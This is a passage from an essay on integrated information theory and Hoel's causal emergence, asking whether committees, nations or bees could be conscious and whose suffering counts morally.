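But the table treats each member as a single on/off unit. A committee with two positions can never have an EI of more than 1 bit, whereas three brains described neuron by neuron have a vast number of states. Under the 2013 theory, the scale with the highest EI would therefore almost certainly be within people's brains. The theory would still give no reason to count three minds rather than one, because EI can be calculated for all three brains as a single system.

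The 2025 theory removes the advantage of size, which strengthens the case for group consciousness. In both committees, the last merge, from three states to two, adds 0.42 to the score, more than the members' joint states contribute. If experience belonged to every contributing scale, a committee could have an experience while its members kept their own. This wouldn't make every crowd conscious, since Jansma and Hoel find that only a small subset of a system's possible scales contributes. But people, committees and whole economies could all be conscious at once if their scales added enough.

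Another result from Varley and Hoel might help a defender of group minds. A macroscale can't carry more total information about the future than its microscale, but some of the information that is redundant at the microscale can become synergistic at the macroscale. In some of their logic networks this happened with no loss of total information. Likewise, the information in a description of a group could depend more on how the parts combine than the information in a finer description does. Under IIT this wouldn't be enough for a group mind, because the group would still need a higher φ_s than its members.

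The 2025 theory itself makes no claim that an economy feels anything, although Hoel mentions macroeconomics as one of the scales that scientists study.

### Whose interests count

IIT and causal emergence cannot settle whose interests matter morally without a moral premise, for example that a being's interests count if it can suffer.

On that premise, finding a complex in a bee's brain wouldn't show that the bee can suffer. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists affect, the way a mood or feeling colours experience, among the features that an experience can lack. A bee could therefore be conscious without anything feeling good or bad to it. To find out whether bees suffer, IIT's proponents would have to identify the causal structure that corresponds to pain in people and look for it in bees. By 2023 they had proposed an account of how space feels and were working on the flow of time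 and the experience of objects.

A larger Φ doesn't necessarily mean greater suffering either. If people weighted interests by Φ, they would have given enormous weight to the interests of Mayeux's ring of 40 logic gates under the 2023 definitions and none after the 2025 revision.

IIT's answer is clearer for groups. As long as citizens are separately conscious, their nation has no experience and so cannot suffer. Policies could still harm the nation in the sense of harming its people. Connecting brains too closely, however, could end the experience of everyone involved, even if their bodies stayed healthy. IIT's proponents also allow for more than one complex in a single brain. After an operation that separates the two halves of the brain, one mind might answer the doctor's questions while a second is unable to speak. On the premise about suffering, the second mind would count too.

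If every scale that contributes in Hoel's 2025 theory had experience, a group's suffering might count in addition to its members'. We would then have to decide whether an event that distressed both a committee and its members was one harm or several. The same problem would arise inside the body. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* presents erasing a network's memories as a way to remove unwanted behaviour without editing genes. If every contributing scale had experience, a doctor who used this method to restore a drug's effect might also alter the experience of something inside the patient.
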